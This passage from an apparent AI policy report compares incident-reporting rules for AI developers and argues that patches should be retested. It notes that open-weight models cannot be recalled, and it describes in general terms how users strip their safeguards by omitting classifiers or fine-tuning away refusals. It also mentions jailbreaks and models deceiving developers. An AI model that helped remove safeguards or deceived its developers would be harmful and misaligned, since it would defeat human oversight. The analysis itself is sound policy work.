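| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
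| New York, from 2027 | Safety incident covered by the Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that it happened |

Under the EU code, a developer also sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one event. It also includes injuries or deaths after someone steals or tampers with a model or the developer loses control of it, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

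A jailbreak that has not yet caused harm would usually fall outside both the EU and California definitions of a reportable incident. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 and the universal jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 probably would not have required a report. Grok's sexualised pictures arguably breached fundamental rights, so the EU code's 15-day reporting deadline may have applied. For the gravest risks, a single successful attack can be enough to cause the harm, and a law triggered by harm requires a report only afterwards.

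None of these rules explicitly requires a developer to prove that its fix works. California asks for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description. It keeps the reports confidential and will issue anonymised yearly summaries starting in 2027, so outsiders will not be able to check individual fixes.

The EU comes closest to requiring developers to retest their patches. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them with simulated attacks and reduce serious risks, and signatories of the EU's code of practice promise safeguards that are robust against jailbreaking. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, ask the developer to reduce it or withdraw the model. These powers let the Commission demand evidence about a patch, but no rule requires the developer to retest it by a fixed date.

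A requirement to retest would be simple to add to the final report. The developer could state which attacks it repeated, on which version and entry points, how many attempts it made and who checked the result. Regulators would have to keep the details secret, and a fixed deadline might encourage developers to choose easy tests. But even a modest test would have caught a patch that failed against the original prompt.

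### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

Every response so far depends on the developer still running the model. Once people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer cannot see their requests, so it cannot filter them, monitor users or divert requests to a weaker model. It can publish a safer version, but the old file keeps working, and a person who wants the dangerous ability has no reason to update.

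A user who downloads a model also controls the software around it, and can leave out a safety classifier supplied as a separate program. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but further training on a small number of examples can often undo it. A licence can forbid misuse, but it will not deter someone already planning a crime.

The developer of a hosted model can stop *n* in the formula for *P* from growing by patching the vulnerability. With an open-weight model, *n* keeps growing as long as anyone has a copy and a reason to use it. An attacker with a copy can also test thousands of prompts in private without risking a ban.

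Some corrections still reach part of the public. Websites that distribute the model file can remove it, and cloud companies that offer the model as a service can add and update filters. Honest businesses will usually install a safer version. Like a keyword block, these measures mainly reduce casual misuse.

Developers therefore have to put the main safeguards in place before release. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the model after trying to remove its safeguards, or offer it only as a hosted service until they understand the risks. Each option has a drawback, since researchers and small companies value open-weight models because no supplier can change the models, switch them off or watch what users do with them. The Fable 5 suspension gave customers another reason to want that independence.

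Open-weight models also limit how long restrictions on hosted ones remain useful. Once a freely available model can find the same software flaws, blocking requests to find them in a hosted model mainly inconveniences defenders, and the capability-gain score on the CJS scale falls. Software repairs made before then remain useful. When Google fixed the V8 flaw that OpenAI had reported, updated copies of Chrome became safe from attacks on that flaw by any model, including those that nobody can patch.
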